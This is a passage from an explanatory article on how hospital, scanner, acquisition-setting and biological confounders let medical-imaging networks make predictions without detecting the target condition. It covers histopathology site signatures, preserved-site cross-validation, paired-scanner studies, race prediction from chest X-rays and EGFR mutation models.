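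Some of what looks like a site signature may belong to a single slide. In *Investigation on potential bias factors in histopathology datasets*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and colleagues (2025) predicted the source of a tile by finding the tiles with the most similar vectors. Accuracy was 96% when other tiles from the same slide were included in the comparison and 48% when they were excluded. With 38 possible sources, 48% is still far above chance. But a study that puts tiles from the same slide in both the training and test sets will exaggerate the signature. Dehkharghanian and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole slides to one set or the other.

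### Colour and texture

To describe the signature, Howard and colleagues first calculated simple colour statistics for each slide, such as the average and spread of its red, green and blue values. These statistics ignore how the pixels are arranged. Texture measures take the arrangement into account by comparing neighbouring pixels. They start from a table P, in which P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs where the first pixel has brightness i and the second has brightness j. One such measure, the *angular second moment*, is

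ASM = Σ P(i, j)²,

summed over all pairs of brightness levels. It is high when a few combinations account for most of the pairs.

Suppose two images each have equal numbers of black and white pixels, so their simple colour statistics are identical. In the first, the pixels form a checkerboard, so half of the side-by-side pairs are black–white and half are white–black, and the ASM is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. In the second, the pixels are in random order, so all four combinations have a share of 0.25 and the ASM is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

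All the colour and texture measures differed between hospitals. The researchers compared them using the F-statistic, which divides the variation between hospitals by the variation among slides from the same hospital. The angular second moment had the highest F-statistic in most of the cancers.

They then tried *stain normalization*, which recolours slides so that their colour statistics match a reference. Reinhard's method adjusts each colour channel separately:

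I′ = σᵣ · (I − μ)/σ + μᵣ,

where I is a pixel's value, μ and σ are the image's mean and standard deviation in that channel, and μᵣ and σᵣ are those of the reference. Macenko's method estimates the colours of the two dyes and adjusts them to the reference. Howard and colleagues also tried converting the tiles to greyscale, with and without evening out the distribution of brightness.

After each of these treatments, the average AUROC for identifying the hospital was still above 0.850 in all six cancers. A greyscale treatment always caused the largest fall. The networks therefore did not need hue, but they may still have relied on staining, because a greyscale image shows how dark the stain is. In breast cancer, normalization reduced some of the colour differences, but every texture measure still varied more between hospitals than any colour measure did.

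Texture is therefore a plausible part of the signature, but these measurements do not establish that the networks used it. Howard and colleagues tested whether each measure differed between hospitals, but did not test whether the measures together could identify a hospital. They also calculated the measures on images shrunk to 5 micrometres per pixel, while the networks received images at about 1 micrometre per pixel. Fine traces such as compression or scanner noise would mostly disappear at the coarser scale. The researchers mention that another group found JPEG quality to be a strong confounder in TCGA, but they did not test whether their own networks detected it.

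A real difference in texture could have several causes, including section thickness, scanner focus or how the tumour cells are packed. Howard and colleagues advise against equalising texture between hospitals because texture is closely linked to tumour biology.

Kheiri and colleagues tried to disrupt colour more thoroughly. They multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, converted the image to greyscale, and retrained their network on the result. Accuracy in identifying which of three sources an image came from fell from 59% to 50%, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracy in classifying the cancer fell from 77% to 74%. Colour apparently contributes to the signature, but about two thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. Some of that may come from recognising slides rather than hospitals, because the training and test sets could contain pieces of the same slide.

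When Howard and colleagues plotted the breast-cancer slides by their vectors in the network, the slides formed a gradient from mostly blue-purple to mostly pink. Slides from one source, Christiana Healthcare, were the easiest to separate from the rest. After Macenko normalization the gradient was less clear, but Christiana's slides still stood out. The researchers could not tell whether subtle differences in stain or something else set them apart.

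### Processing or patients

To separate processing from biology, Howard and colleagues ran a simulation on slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, where preparation should vary less. The slides came from 115 breast-cancer patients whose tumours carried the oestrogen receptor (ER-positive) and 23 whose tumours did not (ER-negative). Networks can detect this biological difference in ordinary H&E slides.

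In each run, they chose 23 target slides and trained a network to pick them out from a group of 69. The other 46 slides were always ER-positive and unaltered. The researchers varied the share of target slides that were ER-negative, to represent a hospital with different patients. They also varied the share whose colour they altered, by increasing hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%, to represent a hospital with a different stain.

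Without the colour change, the AUROC rose steadily as more of the target slides were ER-negative. This relationship broke down as the colour change affected more slides. When all 23 target slides had the change, the AUROC was 1.00, and greyscale gave the lowest value of any normalization, 0.934. The researchers had seen a similar pattern with real hospitals, where recognition was nearly perfect at first and somewhat worse in greyscale. They inferred that networks can recognise hospitals mainly because of processing, rather than differences between patients.

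The simulation shows that a very small change in colour is enough for near-perfect recognition, but it can't show that networks rely on such changes in TCGA, because other causes could produce similar scores. ER status is only one biological difference, whereas the patients of two real hospitals may differ in many ways. A network might recognise that combination of differences much more easily than ER status alone.

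The comparison with clinical records is better evidence for the same conclusion. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) strengthened this comparison by using five TCGA sources with the same type of lung cancer and similar clinical records. For most of the pathology foundation models tested, a linear probe identified a tile's source more than 90% of the time, and more than 80% after stain normalization, compared with 20% by guessing. So processing is probably the main cause, although hospitals could still differ in unrecorded biology or in which part of a tumour they usually sample.

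### Keeping each hospital in one fold

If a network can recognise which hospital a slide came from, ordinary cross-validation will overestimate how well it predicts anything that varies between hospitals. Howard and colleagues propose *preserved-site cross-validation*, which puts all the slides from a hospital in the same fold, so that a network is never tested on slides from a hospital it trained on.

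Suppose six hospitals each contribute ten patients, and a researcher wants to predict a mutation from their slides:

| Hospital | Patients with the mutation | Patients without it | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 6 | 3 |

A program that recognised the hospital and always gave the more common answer there would be right for 42 of the 60 patients (70%) without learning anything about the mutation. Ordinary cross-validation would give roughly that accuracy, because the program would have trained on other patients from every hospital. With the folds in the table, it would not have trained on any patients from the test hospitals, so this strategy would fail.

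The folds also need similar proportions of patients with the mutation, or the test itself would be distorted. Howard and colleagues therefore choose the folds that minimise

Σ (n − N/k)²,

where n is the number of patients of one kind (here, with or without the mutation) in one fold, N is the total number of that kind, k is the number of folds, and the sum covers every kind and every fold. In the example, each fold should ideally have ten patients with the mutation and ten without. The folds in the table achieve this, so their error is 0. Grouping A with C and B with D would give 15 and 5 in one fold and 5 and 15 in another, an error of 4 × 5² = 100.

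The researchers applied the method to 58 combinations of cancer and predicted feature. Perfect balance was possible in 32 of them, and the seven with serious imbalances were all in colorectal cancer. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC when each hospital's data stayed in one fold, and networks could no longer predict 20. Across all 58 combinations, AUROC fell by an average of 0.069. The table shows some of the larger changes.

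| Cancer | Predicted feature | Ordinary AUROC | Preserved-site AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung, squamous | ancestry | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colorectal | ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Lung, squamous | *ALK* gene fusion | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Head and neck | *RHOA* mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Lung, squamous | three years without progression | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Colorectal | mucinous type | 0.788 | 0.712 |

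An AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, can occur if a stain associated with the mutation at the training hospitals is associated with its absence at the test hospitals. It can also occur by chance, especially when the mutation is rare and the test set has few positive cases.

The fall in performance at new hospitals is better explained by networks relying on hospital traces for features that are hard to see in tissue than by unfamiliar colours. Unfamiliar colours should affect most predictions, but several barely changed, including tumour grade, ER status and the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer, all of which have a clear basis in the tissue. However, a change in colour may also disrupt faint biological signals more than strong ones.

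Stain normalization helped here even though it had failed to hide the hospital. The share of predictable features that became undetectable fell from 36% without normalization to 27% with Reinhard's method and 17.5% with Macenko's. Making hospital traces harder to use may be enough to change what a network learns.

Murchan and colleagues point out that preserved-site cross-validation gives a fairer estimate of accuracy but doesn't prevent a network from learning hospital traces. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital.

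### Ancestry and the hospital

Patients' ancestry varies greatly between hospitals because hospitals serve different areas. The fall to near 0.5 in breast and squamous lung cancer suggests that the networks had mostly identified the hospital and inferred ancestry from that.

Howard and colleagues tested this explanation on breast-cancer patients from the University of Chicago, the only source where most patients had African ancestry. If a network had linked Chicago's staining to African ancestry, it should wrongly assign that ancestry to Chicago's European patients. Such errors were significantly more common under ordinary cross-validation than when all of a hospital's patients were kept in one fold. The result fits the explanation, but the Chicago group included only three European patients. The statistical test also treated their tiles as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger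 than it is.

Tissue can also contain information about ancestry that doesn't depend on a hospital's stain. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Patient Self-reported Race From Skin Histological Images with Deep Learning*, used skin slides from several New York sites, all stained and scanned at one central laboratory. After they limited the data to skin diseases, the AUROC was 0.799 for identifying White patients and 0.762 for Black patients. The networks' attention was highest in the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, which contains the pigment-producing cells. The AUROC fell by about 0.05 when the tiles showing the epidermis were removed.

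Even with central staining, differences between the sites affected the results. The AUROC for Asian patients was 0.795, but 61% of them had haemorrhoids, largely because about half of the Asian patients came from one site. The AUROC fell to 0.570 when Chen and colleagues removed the haemorrhoid cases and other conditions outside their skin-disease categories. The networks had probably been recognising haemorrhoids, which were common among one site's patients.

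### Removing a signature without describing it

A hospital label can also help to remove the signature. Murchan and colleagues used ComBat, a method from genetics that adjusts each number in a model's vectors according to the hospital:

Y′ = (Y − α − γ)/δ + α,

where Y is the original number, α is its average over all hospitals, γ is the hospital's typical shift from that average, and δ is the hospital's typical stretching of the values. ComBat estimates γ and δ from the data, so nobody has to know what caused them.

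In five of the six combinations of cancer and pretrained network, ComBat reduced the AUROC for identifying the hospital to no better than guessing. In the sixth, the AUROC only fell from 0.961 to 0.887, perhaps because that network represented the hospital through combinations of numbers, which ComBat does not adjust. Correcting only the shift worked about as well as correcting both the shift and the stretching. Much of the signature in these vectors is therefore a constant offset for each hospital, but this doesn't identify what differs in the image.

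The researchers made heatmaps of how far ComBat moved each tile's vector. The largest changes were at pen marks for one hospital, at tissue folds, debris and fat for another, and in loose connective tissue for a third. However, ComBat changes each number in the vector by −γ + (Y − α − γ)(1/δ − 1). The first term is a constant offset, the same for every tile from a hospital, so only the second term can create a pattern on the heatmap. The second term is largest for tiles that are unusual for their hospital, and pen marks and folds would stand out for that reason alone. The heatmaps therefore cannot be used to locate the constant offset, which was the more important part of the signature.

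ComBat also removes real differences between patients if they affect a hospital's average. With one pretrained network, it lowered the AUROC for predicting race in colon cancer from 0.835 to 0.471. In Howard and colleagues' colorectal data, ancestry could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.795 when each hospital stayed in one fold. The two studies defined the groups differently, and Howard and colleagues could not balance some of their colorectal folds well. But because race and hospital were strongly linked, ComBat may also have removed a real biological signal.

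ComBat hardly changed how well two other features in colon cancer could be predicted. The AUROC for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, was 0.667 before ComBat and 0.669 after, and the AUROC for *BRAF* mutations was 0.728 before and 0.741 after. However, predictions that still worked after ComBat did not always work on slides from elsewhere. With another of the pretrained networks, the AUROC for *TP53* mutations was still 0.675 after ComBat, but only 0.500 on slides from a separate collection.

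### Causes that share a hospital

If every slide from a hospital has a thick section, a dark stain and traces of an old scanner, the hospital label cannot show which of these a network detects. If the hospital also treats only one disease, the label cannot show whether the network detects the preparation or the disease. Dehkharghanian and colleagues counted 141 institutions in TCGA, 57 of which had contributed only one type of cancer.

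*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examines an extreme case with 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. A network that distinguished mutant mice from controls was 87.2% accurate on a balanced test set, and a program given only the study each mouse came from was 87.4% accurate. The network misclassified 68% of the controls from studies that also contributed mutants, compared with 4% of the controls from studies that contributed none.

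In a second task, the network had to identify which of 16 genetic changes a mouse had, and each change appeared in only one study. Holding out a study would remove its genetic changes from the training data, so preserved-site cross-validation is impossible. Schuler and Schuler recommend comparing a network with a program given only the records, rather than with guessing. In the example of six hospitals, the network would have to beat 70% rather than 50%.

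Another approach is to compare only patients from the same source. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) does this in TCGA for predictions of mutation burden, the number of mutations in a tumour. Five foundation models had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.88 across all sources, but between 0.60 and 0.69 within sources. Each TCGA site code covers one cancer at one institution, so comparing patients within a code also removes the differences between cancers. The fall could be due to the hospital, the type of cancer or both.

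Some misleading associations have nothing to do with hospitals. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that molecular features of tumours often occur together or vary with clinical features across several cancers. These links can be the same at every hospital.

Hospitals can also share processing traces. Murchan and colleagues note that several sources may use the same scanner or staining protocol, so a network could rely on the same trace in the training and test folds without losing accuracy, even in preserved-site cross-validation.

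## What scanner, date and exposure records add

A hospital label combines all the differences between two hospitals. Records of the scanner, date or machine settings can separate some of those differences, but only if the recorded fact varies while other things stay the same.

As a rough model, suppose a network's vector for a slide is a sum of three parts,

z = t + p + s,

where t comes from the patient's tissue, p from the preparation of the slide and s from the scanner. Two scans of the same slide differ only by s₁ − s₂, so a network that can tell them apart must be detecting the scanner. Slides from two hospitals on one scanner differ by (t₁ − t₂) + (p₁ − p₂). That rules out the scanner but leaves patients and preparation mixed together.

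### Elimination in 427 melanoma slides

Schmitt and colleagues made both comparisons. They collected 427 H&E slides of melanoma, a skin cancer, from five German institutes, one per patient. They trained a standard network to predict each of four facts about a slide. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracies within each class.

| Fact to predict | Slides | Held fixed | Balanced accuracy |
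|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 54 from Friedrichshafen, each scanned on a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu | patient, tissue, preparation | 100% |
| Institute | 231 from four institutes | scanner type (Zeiss) | 97.9% |
| Year of preparation | pairs of years from one Heidelberg institute or from Kiel | institute, scanner type | 56.1% to 83.5% |
| Patient's age (48 or under, or over 78) | Kiel only | institute, scanner type | 87.5% |

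Guessing gives 50% in every row except the institute, where four choices make it 25%.

Image resizing could also explain the 100%, which Schmitt and colleagues attribute to the scanner's hardware and software on the grounds that nothing else differed between the two scans of a slide. The Zeiss scans were slightly finer (0.22 micrometres per pixel, against 0.23), so the researchers shrank them to match. They resized only the Zeiss images, and resizing leaves traces that networks can detect, as Ramos and colleagues found with photographs. The scanners probably differ enough to produce the result without resizing, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

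When comparing the institutes, the researchers excluded Kiel because its different scanner would have made its slides identifiable. The other four shared a scanner type and a processing pipeline, so the researchers concluded that the difference most likely arose during preparation. Preparation includes cutting, fixing, staining and mounting, and no record distinguishes the effects of these steps.

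The elimination is also less complete than they suggest, because the patients differed too. The four institutes were a university pathology institute, a hospital skin department and two private practices, which may well see different kinds of patients. The age experiment shows that a network can detect at least one difference between patients, their age, from a skin slide. Preparation is the most likely explanation for the 97.9%, but the design rules out only the scanner type.

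At Kiel, the network distinguished slides from 2014 and 2016 with 82.0% accuracy and those from 2015 and 2017 with 83.5%, but those from 2016 and 2018 with only 56.7%. If the slides had merely faded with age, accuracy should have been roughly the same for all three pairs, since the years in each are two apart. A single abrupt change around the start of 2016, such as a new staining protocol, would explain all three results, because 2016 and 2018 would both fall after it. The dates can narrow down when something changed, but only the laboratory's notes could show what it was.

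The test sets were small, with a minimum of ten slides per class. Setting aside a fifth of the Friedrichshafen slides would give about 22 test scans, and a perfect score on 22 scans is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. The paper's confidence intervals don't reflect this uncertainty, because they describe variation between five training runs, not between samples of slides. The researchers also kept training short so that the networks would learn only prominent signals. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean the images contain no signal of the year.

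They concede that "there is no proof to show what the model actually learned". With so few slides, an unrecorded artefact could have correlated with the classes by chance.

### One slide on several scanners

Later collections extend the paired design to more scanners. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 48 H&E slides on five scanners from four manufacturers. They aligned each slide's five images by matching landmarks, then cut out ten regions from each slide, each 0.8 millimetres wide, which gave 480 regions with five images each.

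Pairing can reveal a difference that is otherwise hard to see. Suppose the average brightness of a region varies between 150 and 220 depending on the tissue, and one scanner always adds 5. The brightness values from the two scanners would overlap almost completely, but subtracting one image's value from its partner's would give 5 every time. When Ryu and colleagues plotted colour statistics and network vectors for all 2,400 images, the scanners overlapped heavily. When they plotted each image's difference from its partner on one reference scanner, the Leica AT2, the scanners separated clearly in the vectors. The scanners also separated in colour, except for the GT450, another Leica model.

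The scanner also changed predictions. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue, using slides from two of the five scanners. They compared its outlines of the same tissue across scanners using the *Dice score*, twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The score averaged 84.9 out of 100 over the ten pairs of scanners and was 75.6 for the worst pair. Some of the disagreement may come from imperfect alignment. A second scan on the same machine would have shown how much, but the collection has only one scan of each slide per scanner.

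Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, used 323 lung-cancer specimens, each scanned on six scanners at 40× magnification and on one of them again at 20×. They trained classifiers on the vectors of five pathology foundation models to predict mutations in *EGFR*, a gene that matters for treatment. On 224 held-out specimens, they measured how far the prediction changed with the scanner:

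CoV = (1/M) Σ σₘ / |μₘ|,

where M is the number of specimens, and μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's raw outputs for specimen m. The table gives the results before they applied a training method designed to reduce the variation.

| Foundation model | AUROC for *EGFR* | Variation across scanners | Variation across magnifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
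| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |

A plot of a model's vectors doesn't reliably show how stable its predictions are. In a two-dimensional plot, UNI was the only one of the five models that did not group slides by scanner, yet its predictions varied more than those of Phikon or H-Optimus-0.

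These figures are hard to translate into consequences for patients. The raw output is 0 when the classifier gives a probability of 50%, so dividing by the mean inflates the variation for uncertain cases. Outputs of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on three scanners give a variation of 0.1, while 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.67, although the spread is the same. Carloni and colleagues do not report how many specimens changed from positive to negative.

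A model can keep its AUROC on a new scanner and still classify some patients differently. If every probability fell by 0.1, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, would be unchanged, but a patient at 0.55 would drop below a threshold of 0.5. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites studies of rescanned slides in which AUROC was largely stable but the probabilities shifted, so a fixed threshold detected a different share of the true cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar result and adds that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

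The simple sum z = t + p + s treats the scanner's effect as the same for every slide, which is only partly true. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used SCORPION to learn how vectors shift between scanners. Its correction predicted the shift for one region from other regions of the same slide, and reduced the distance between paired vectors by 16.3% to 38.5%. Regions from the same slide helped more than unrelated regions from the same scanner. The shift therefore seems to depend on the slide as well as the scanner, so even a perfect record of scanner names would not fully determine it.

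Few collections include rescans, but Camelyon17 allows a weaker comparison because three of its five hospitals share a scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted vectors from the foundation model Phikon-v2 for tiles from all five. Tiles from the three hospitals that share a scanner formed a single cluster, while tiles from the other two, which each have their own scanner, formed two separate clusters. Automatic clustering had an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 with hospital and 0.00 with diagnosis, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

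This suggests that the scanner is the largest influence on that model's vectors. A plot shows only the largest differences, while a trained network can find smaller ones, so this result is consistent with the 97.9% that Schmitt and colleagues obtained for institutes with one scanner type. For the two separate hospitals, however, the scanner's effect still can't be separated from the effects of everything else particular to them.

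### What X-ray files record

Radiology files usually carry more metadata than slide files. Most hospitals store X-rays in the DICOM format, whose header has fields for the machine, date, tube voltage and exposure. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, a study of breast X-rays, points out that the physical settings use standard units, so they are comparable between manufacturers.

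*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, along with five facts about each patient and 14 about how the hospital handled the image, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the order was marked urgent. From the image alone, models predicted the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, whether the order was urgent with 0.79 and fracture with 0.78. The 14 facts about handling predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89.

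To test whether the fracture model was detecting fractures, they ran the same model on different test sets. They matched each of 207 images with a fracture to a fracture-free image with records as similar as possible, then repeated the matching using more and more of the records.

| Records used for matching | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient records, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
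| Patient and hospital records | 0.52 |

Someone who had recorded only age and sex would have concluded that the fracture model was sound. When Badgeley and colleagues matched cases on all the recorded variables, the model did no better than guessing. They conclude that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, through those variables.

The drops in the table can't be assigned to particular records. Matching on patient records also happened to equalise the fracture rate between the two most common scanners, so the fall to 0.67 may be partly a scanner effect. This model was also unusually likely to depend on the scanner, because it reduced each image to ten numbers that captured the main ways the images varied, and the scanner was the largest source of that variation. A fracture is a small detail that such a summary could easily lose. When the researchers ran the same kind of test on another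 group's model, which zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer records to match for that dataset.

Many collections lack the records needed for this kind of test. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public X-ray datasets did not include acquisition settings or hospital records. The breast X-ray study had the settings for images from three Hungarian hospitals, but not for the two public datasets it also used. Records can also be incomplete or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a header field gave the direction of the X-ray for only 56.5% of 22,274 images, and that 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

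### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known signal in radiology that people cannot see is one that predicts a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider impossible from an X-ray. They used three large sets of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University) and smaller sets of other scans. To find the signal, they tested candidate explanations one by one. Some tests predicted race from other facts instead of the image, while others altered the image.

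| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest pixels clipped, to hide bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-ray with the areas marked by heatmaps covered | at least 0.67 |

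The signal was spread across the image, so networks usually performed almost as well on one ninth of the image as on the whole. It was also present in both coarse and fine detail. Networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues report that they were "unable to isolate specific image features that were responsible".

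One result fits less well with their conclusion that disease was not the cause. When they trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was 0.75. This may only be because balancing left fewer images for training, but the article doesn't discuss the figure.

There is also evidence against differences in how hospitals take X-rays as the explanation. Performance held up on images from a single machine or a single hospital, and networks trained at one hospital system worked at the others, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. A quirk of one hospital would not carry over like that, though a practice shared by the hospitals would, just as the effect of a shared staining protocol can persist under preserved-site cross-validation.

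One such habit is the choice of view. According to *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, patients who can walk usually have the X-ray taken from back to front, while immobile or critically ill patients often have it taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If racial groups differ in how ill they are when they reach the hospital, the view will carry some information about race at every hospital. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness in CXR Diagnosis* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as finding that technical parameters such as the view contribute substantially to the recognition of race. According to the title of Lotter's study, mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias.

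Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, restricted their images to one make and model of machine, one tube voltage (which the paper gives as both 120 and 125 kilovolts) and a narrow range of exposure. A network given the full image still had an AUROC of 0.99, the same as without the restrictions. Differences in machine, voltage and exposure are therefore not needed to recognise race. They could still contribute when they are available, because a network that loses one trace can learn to use another. The researchers did not restrict the view.

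Burns and colleagues then discarded the structure of the image and kept only the share of pixels at each of 255 grey levels. With 298,827 images, this was enough for an AUROC of 0.77. Part of the signal is therefore very simple, but its meaning is unclear because grey levels depend on the settings, the hospital's image processing and the patient's build. The researchers acknowledge that traces of build remain in the counts.

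Age and sex seem to explain only a little of how networks recognise race. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested a race-prediction model on sets in which they varied the share of women, or of people over 40, in opposite directions for White and non-White patients. Across the full range, the AUROC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 for sex and to 0.85 for age. They conclude that other features like these may be the main way networks recognise race. But a model that mostly detected sex should have failed when the link between sex and race was reversed, and this one still performed well.

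Acquisition settings account for some of the signal and patient characteristics for some more, but nobody has identified a feature that accounts for the rest. A summary of a 2023 workshop at the US National Cancer Institute describes the explanation as unknown and suggests that it may involve differences in general health and disease severity.

### What each record can establish

The table shows what each kind of record can add if the record is accurate and the recorded fact varies separately from the diagnosis. Often the recorded fact does not vary separately.

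| Record | Can establish | Can only suggest | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | that a model can tell the sources apart | that preparation is the reason | patients, preparation, scanner, dates |
| Scanner model | that a signal remains when every image comes from one model | that the scanner causes a difference between hospitals | patients and preparation; individual machines of the same model |
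| Settings | that a signal remains when the settings are equal | that the settings carry the signal when they vary | how ill the patient was, body build, choice of view |
| Date | that images from one laboratory changed, and roughly when | that a new protocol or ageing caused the change | everything else that changed at the time, including patients |
| Stain batch | that batches differ, if each contains similar patients and diagnoses | that the dye is the reason | other steps carried out on the same days |
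| Paired scan | that changing the scanner changes the image or prediction for the same tissue | which part of the scanning process matters | optics, colour processing, compression, resizing |

The entry for stain batch is largely hypothetical, because public collections rarely record batches. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* trains on tiles matched across both scanners and stains. Researchers who have such tiles could use a matched design for staining too, varying the stain while keeping the tissue nearly constant.

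Using several records together narrows the candidates further, but it also divides the images into smaller groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for racial differences in false positive rate. The difference was statistically significant in 114 models when patients were compared within hospitals, in 102 when they were also matched on view, and in 88 when they were matched on age as well. View and age may explain the difference in some of the 26 models that lost significance, but others may have the same difference as before, with too few comparable patients left to detect it. The comparisons became less sensitive as records were added. For AUROC, which the study tested in the same groups, a difference had to reach 0.066 to be significant within hospitals and 0.143 with all three records held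 fixed.

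## When the hidden signal is biological

A network can also rely on a misleading signal in the tissue itself. Records of which hospital and scanner produced a slide are then little help, because a biological association can be the same everywhere. The problem is hardest with models that predict a gene mutation from an H&E slide. Pathologists can check a tumour detector's answer by looking at the slide, but they cannot see most mutations, so they have no agreed appearance to compare with the features the model uses. Sequencing the DNA shows whether a prediction is right, but not how the model reached it.

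An accurate model may be detecting a visible effect of the mutation that pathologists had missed. It may instead be detecting a *correlate*, another property of the tumour that often accompanies the mutation. The correlate could be a different mutation, or the tumour's *grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. Pathologists may know the correlate well without knowing that the model relies on it.

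### The case for a discovery

Mutations can alter proteins in ways that change how cells grow and fit together, so some could plausibly leave a visible trace. Caicedo, Arevalo and colleagues tested this in *Cell Painting predicts impact of lung cancer variants*. They used 325 gene constructs to make cells from a single lung-cancer line overproduce variants of 50 genes. For many of the variants, images of the cells contained enough information to determine the effect on the gene's function. The cells were otherwise alike, so tumor grade or patient age cannot explain the result. But the cells produced unusually large amounts of each protein, and the stains marked structures inside the cell that H&E does not pick out. The experiment shows that mutations can change how cells look, but not that the change is detectable in an ordinary slide.

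The best evidence from patients concerns *EGFR*, the lung-cancer gene whose mutations determine which drug a patient receives first. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained a model, EAGLE, to detect these mutations using 5,174 slides from one New York cancer centre. Its AUROC was 0.847 on other slides from that centre and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. The researchers also scanned 224 slides on three scanners, and the model's scores for the same slide correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 between scanners. They then ran a *silent trial*, in which the model analysed new cases as they arrived but did not influence treatment. Its AUROC was 0.890 on 197 samples from primary tumours.

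*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with AUROCs of 0.83 for 1,759 American patients and 0.81 for 339 Europeans. A trace of one hospital's stain could hardly produce these results.

EAGLE's mistakes also suggest that it detects something biological. When it wrongly predicted an *EGFR* mutation in the silent trial, the tumour had a related change in another gene, such as *ERBB2*, *MET* or *ROS1*. Campanella and colleagues think that these changes, which switch on similar growth signals, make tumours look alike. If so, the model detects a real effect of mutations, though not one specific to *EGFR*. But it would make the same mistakes if it had learned to recognise a type of tumour in which all of these changes are common.

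The model may be useful under either explanation. Campanella and colleagues calculated that relying on EAGLE for the clearest cases would have avoided 18% to 43% of the rapid genetic tests in the trial, depending on the thresholds. Sequencing would still have to confirm a mutation before treatment.

### The case for a correlate

Grade and growth pattern affect large areas of tissue, so they are probably much easier to learn than a subtle effect of one gene. They also occur with the mutation at many hospitals, so a model that relies on them can pass a test on slides from other hospitals.

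Shahamatdar and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *Deceptive learning in histopathology*. They trained networks to distinguish *KRAS*-mutated from *EGFR*-mutated tumours, using 221 whole-slide images from patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the same cancer that EAGLE analyses. The networks did better than chance, but they did so by exploiting a link between the mutations and the tumour's histological subtype, the pattern in which its cells grow.

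The researchers tested the networks on small regions of tissue that they had cut out with a laser and sequenced separately. The networks failed to generalise to these regions. The same kinds of network learned trustworthy strategies for two other tasks: finding tumour in a slide, which a pathologist can check by eye, and identifying the organ where a tumour had started.

The regional results were metadata created specifically for this test. Sequencing normally gives one result for a whole sample, which then becomes the label for every tile. Suppose a tumour has both gland-like and solid areas, and all of it carries an *EGFR* mutation. A network that relied on growth pattern would make different predictions for the two areas. With a single result for the slide, that disagreement could reflect a real difference in mutation between the areas, but separate results would show that the network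 was wrong. A network might also fail on small regions because it needs more of the surrounding tissue, so the link with subtype is important evidence.

### A worked example: *BRAF* and microsatellite instability

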